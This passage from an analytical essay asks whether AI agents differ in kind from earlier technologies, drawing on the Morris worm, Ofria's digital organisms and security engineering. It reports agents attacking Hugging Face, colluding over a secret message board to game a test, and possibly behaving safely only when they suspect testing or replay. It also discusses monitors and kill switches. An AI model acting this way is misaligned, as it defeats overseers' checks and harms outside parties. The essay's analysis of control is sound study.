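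How much redundancy helps depends on whether errors are random or systematic, two kinds that Hägele and colleagues tried to separate. If a model gives a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, at random, a majority vote of three runs is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and a vote of five about 6 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made errors less erratic, and that trying again often fixed a failure. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, adding votes doesn't help. An agent adds a further problem, because it can keep looking until it finds a weakness that all the barriers share.

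A fix made after an accident can backfire when the system pursues goals. Changing inspections after the Aloha accident did not cause aluminium to crack somewhere else. But if a company trains an agent not to attack outsiders, the agent may stop attacking them, or it may stop only when it suspects a test. UK AISI could not tell which was true of Anthropic's newer models, so a backfire is a real possibility there, though nobody has shown that it has happened.

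Shutdown is not simple for ordinary systems either. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, but its core still needed cooling and later melted. Today's agents are easier to stop in one respect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models that broke into Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's machines. They had reached the internet but had not copied themselves out, so OpenAI could still switch them off, although the delay in discovering what they were doing was a problem.

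None of the five remedies fails completely against an agent, which supports the view that agents are continuous with earlier technologies. But three of them can backfire because the agent adjusts to what people do. That is a difference in kind by the proposed criterion, although for shutdown this effect is still mostly theoretical.

### Worms and digital organisms

Self-spreading programs are a hard case for the view that goal pursuit makes a difference in kind. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Morris meant only to measure the size of the network, but within hours the worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and overloaded them. Morris thought of sending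 a second worm to stop the first, then realised that he had lost control of the situation.

The overload came partly from a precaution. As the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction explained in 1991, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to defend their computers by making them falsely answer "yes", so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven, which was far too often. The worm could therefore respond to this countermeasure, but only because Morris had anticipated it. The program did not change while teams at MIT and Berkeley took it apart overnight.

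The essay treats both the worm and the Hugging Face attack as normal accidents that society can learn from, as it did after the worm by setting up a national emergency response team. The institutional lesson is sensible, but the classification is too quick. The essay uses "normal accident" to mean a failure that complex technology makes inevitable, and does not identify the separate small failures whose interaction Perrow's definition requires. More importantly, people needed to understand the worm only once to defeat it.

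Carlsmith concedes that computer viruses and pathogens are closer to AI agents than contamination is, though they do not plan. He also cites an experiment that makes the distinction less clear. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random changes, and wanted to stop them from copying faster over time. He paused the system after each change, measured the new organism's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

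The organisms had no plans and didn't understand that they were being tested. Ofria's remedy still backfired twice, because his filter kept whichever organisms passed it. If the criterion is how a system responds to remedies, these organisms belong with the AI agents, and the worm with the ARPANET's bad updates.

The criterion is whether a system changes in ways that defeat countermeasures, and a system can adapt without doing that. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an older fault called bursting, in which a controller that adjusts itself to a machine works well for a long time, then suddenly swings back and forth, then recovers. During the calm period it receives too little information, so its estimates drift. The controller adapts, but nothing in it selects for changes that defeat the engineer. Pursuing a goal is one way for a system to meet the criterion, and probably the fastest, because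 an agent can adapt after reading an error message, whereas evolution takes many generations.

### Saboteurs, safety and security

Engineers have long treated safety and security as separate disciplines. Safety engineers deal with accidents and ask how often each kind of failure will happen. Security engineers deal with people who mean harm. They assume an attacker will look for the weakest point, so an average failure rate is of little use to them. Because this division arose long before AI agents, it is evidence that facing an opponent makes a practical difference.

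Safety and security can conflict, as when a door that should open easily in a fire must also stay locked against intruders. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door had worked as its designers intended. Leveson might call this a system accident, but it differs from her example of the frozen chemical reactor because the co-pilot, who was part of the system, intended the crash.

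Carlsmith names computer security as perhaps the closest existing discipline to what agents require. Practitioners seem to be reaching the same view, even when they describe the problem differently. Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares the Hugging Face attack to an industrial accident because it harmed a company that had no contract with OpenAI, much as a chemical plume harms a town downwind. The comparison is apt in describing who gets hurt, but the paper's remedies come from computer security. It recommends isolating agents on the assumption that they are adversarial, monitoring them without relying on their own logs, and having a kill switch that does not depend on the agent policing itself. Chemical plants also need shutoff valves, but their engineers do not have to plan for chemicals that try to defeat them.

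This weakens both the claim that AI agents are wholly new and the claim that they are only another complex technology. They combine a safety problem with a security problem, and people have some experience of both.

### Many agents at once

Groups of agents may produce both problems together. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in 2020 that keeping one AI system under one person's control would not guarantee control over many systems that serve many people. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) summarises a later report in which Hammond and colleagues sort the risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

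Miscoordination is close to what Perrow described. Two agents can each do their job correctly and still interfere with each other, as Amazon's Enactors did. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 AI agents developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had. Nobody planned these, and testing one agent at a time would not have found them. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents that work together in companies, lists normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated several of its categories.

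Collusion is different because it directly undermines redundancy. If one agent checks another's work, the check protects people only as long as the two don't cooperate against it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face case, thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Perrow would recognise these exchanges as hidden interactions, and the agents used them to get better results in their test. Here complexity and goal pursuit are both part of the explanation, because the agents created the complexity while searching for a way to succeed.

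### What is new if people already had human adversaries

Banks, armies and nuclear plants have long dealt with dishonest insiders, so opposition alone doesn't make AI agents new. Four things seem to change with AI agents, and not all of them make matters worse.

The first is deterrence. Most employees who could steal don't, partly because they fear losing their jobs or going to prison. Williams and Yampolskiy note that punishing an AI would be meaningless at present. People can still keep an agent from gaining by cheating if they catch it early, as with the robot and its switch, but they can't rely on it to fear punishment afterwards.

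Agents are also copies of one another, which changes the risk from insiders. Suppose each of Sagan's guards has a 1 per cent chance of being an insider. If ten guards are chosen independently, the chance that at least one is an insider is about 10 per cent, and the chance that all ten are is practically zero. If the ten are copies of one model and behave alike, both chances are 1 per cent. Copies are safer where a single traitor could do the damage, but far more dangerous where safety depends on one guard reporting another. Real copies don't behave identically, so the actual chances lie between these two cases. Maas's advice to use varied designs reduces the risk that all the guards are insiders but raises the risk that at least one is.

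Defenders can also replay an AI agent's decision with different information, which they cannot do with an employee who has stolen something. Järviniemi and colleagues did roughly this 25 times with Mythos 5. This is a large advantage over human adversaries, provided that a model does not behave differently when it suspects a replay. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can examine a model's internal workings, though they admit that the value of this depends on how well researchers learn to interpret them.

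The last change is in ability. Security measures work against human insiders partly because the guards are about as clever as the insiders. Carlsmith worries about agents that plan much better than the people watching them, and past experience with human saboteurs is a poor guide to such agents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that agents should be compared with people who have AI to help them. If they are right, the two sides stay roughly even as long as the defenders' AI can be trusted, but an agent that helps to guard other agents raises the same question of trust.
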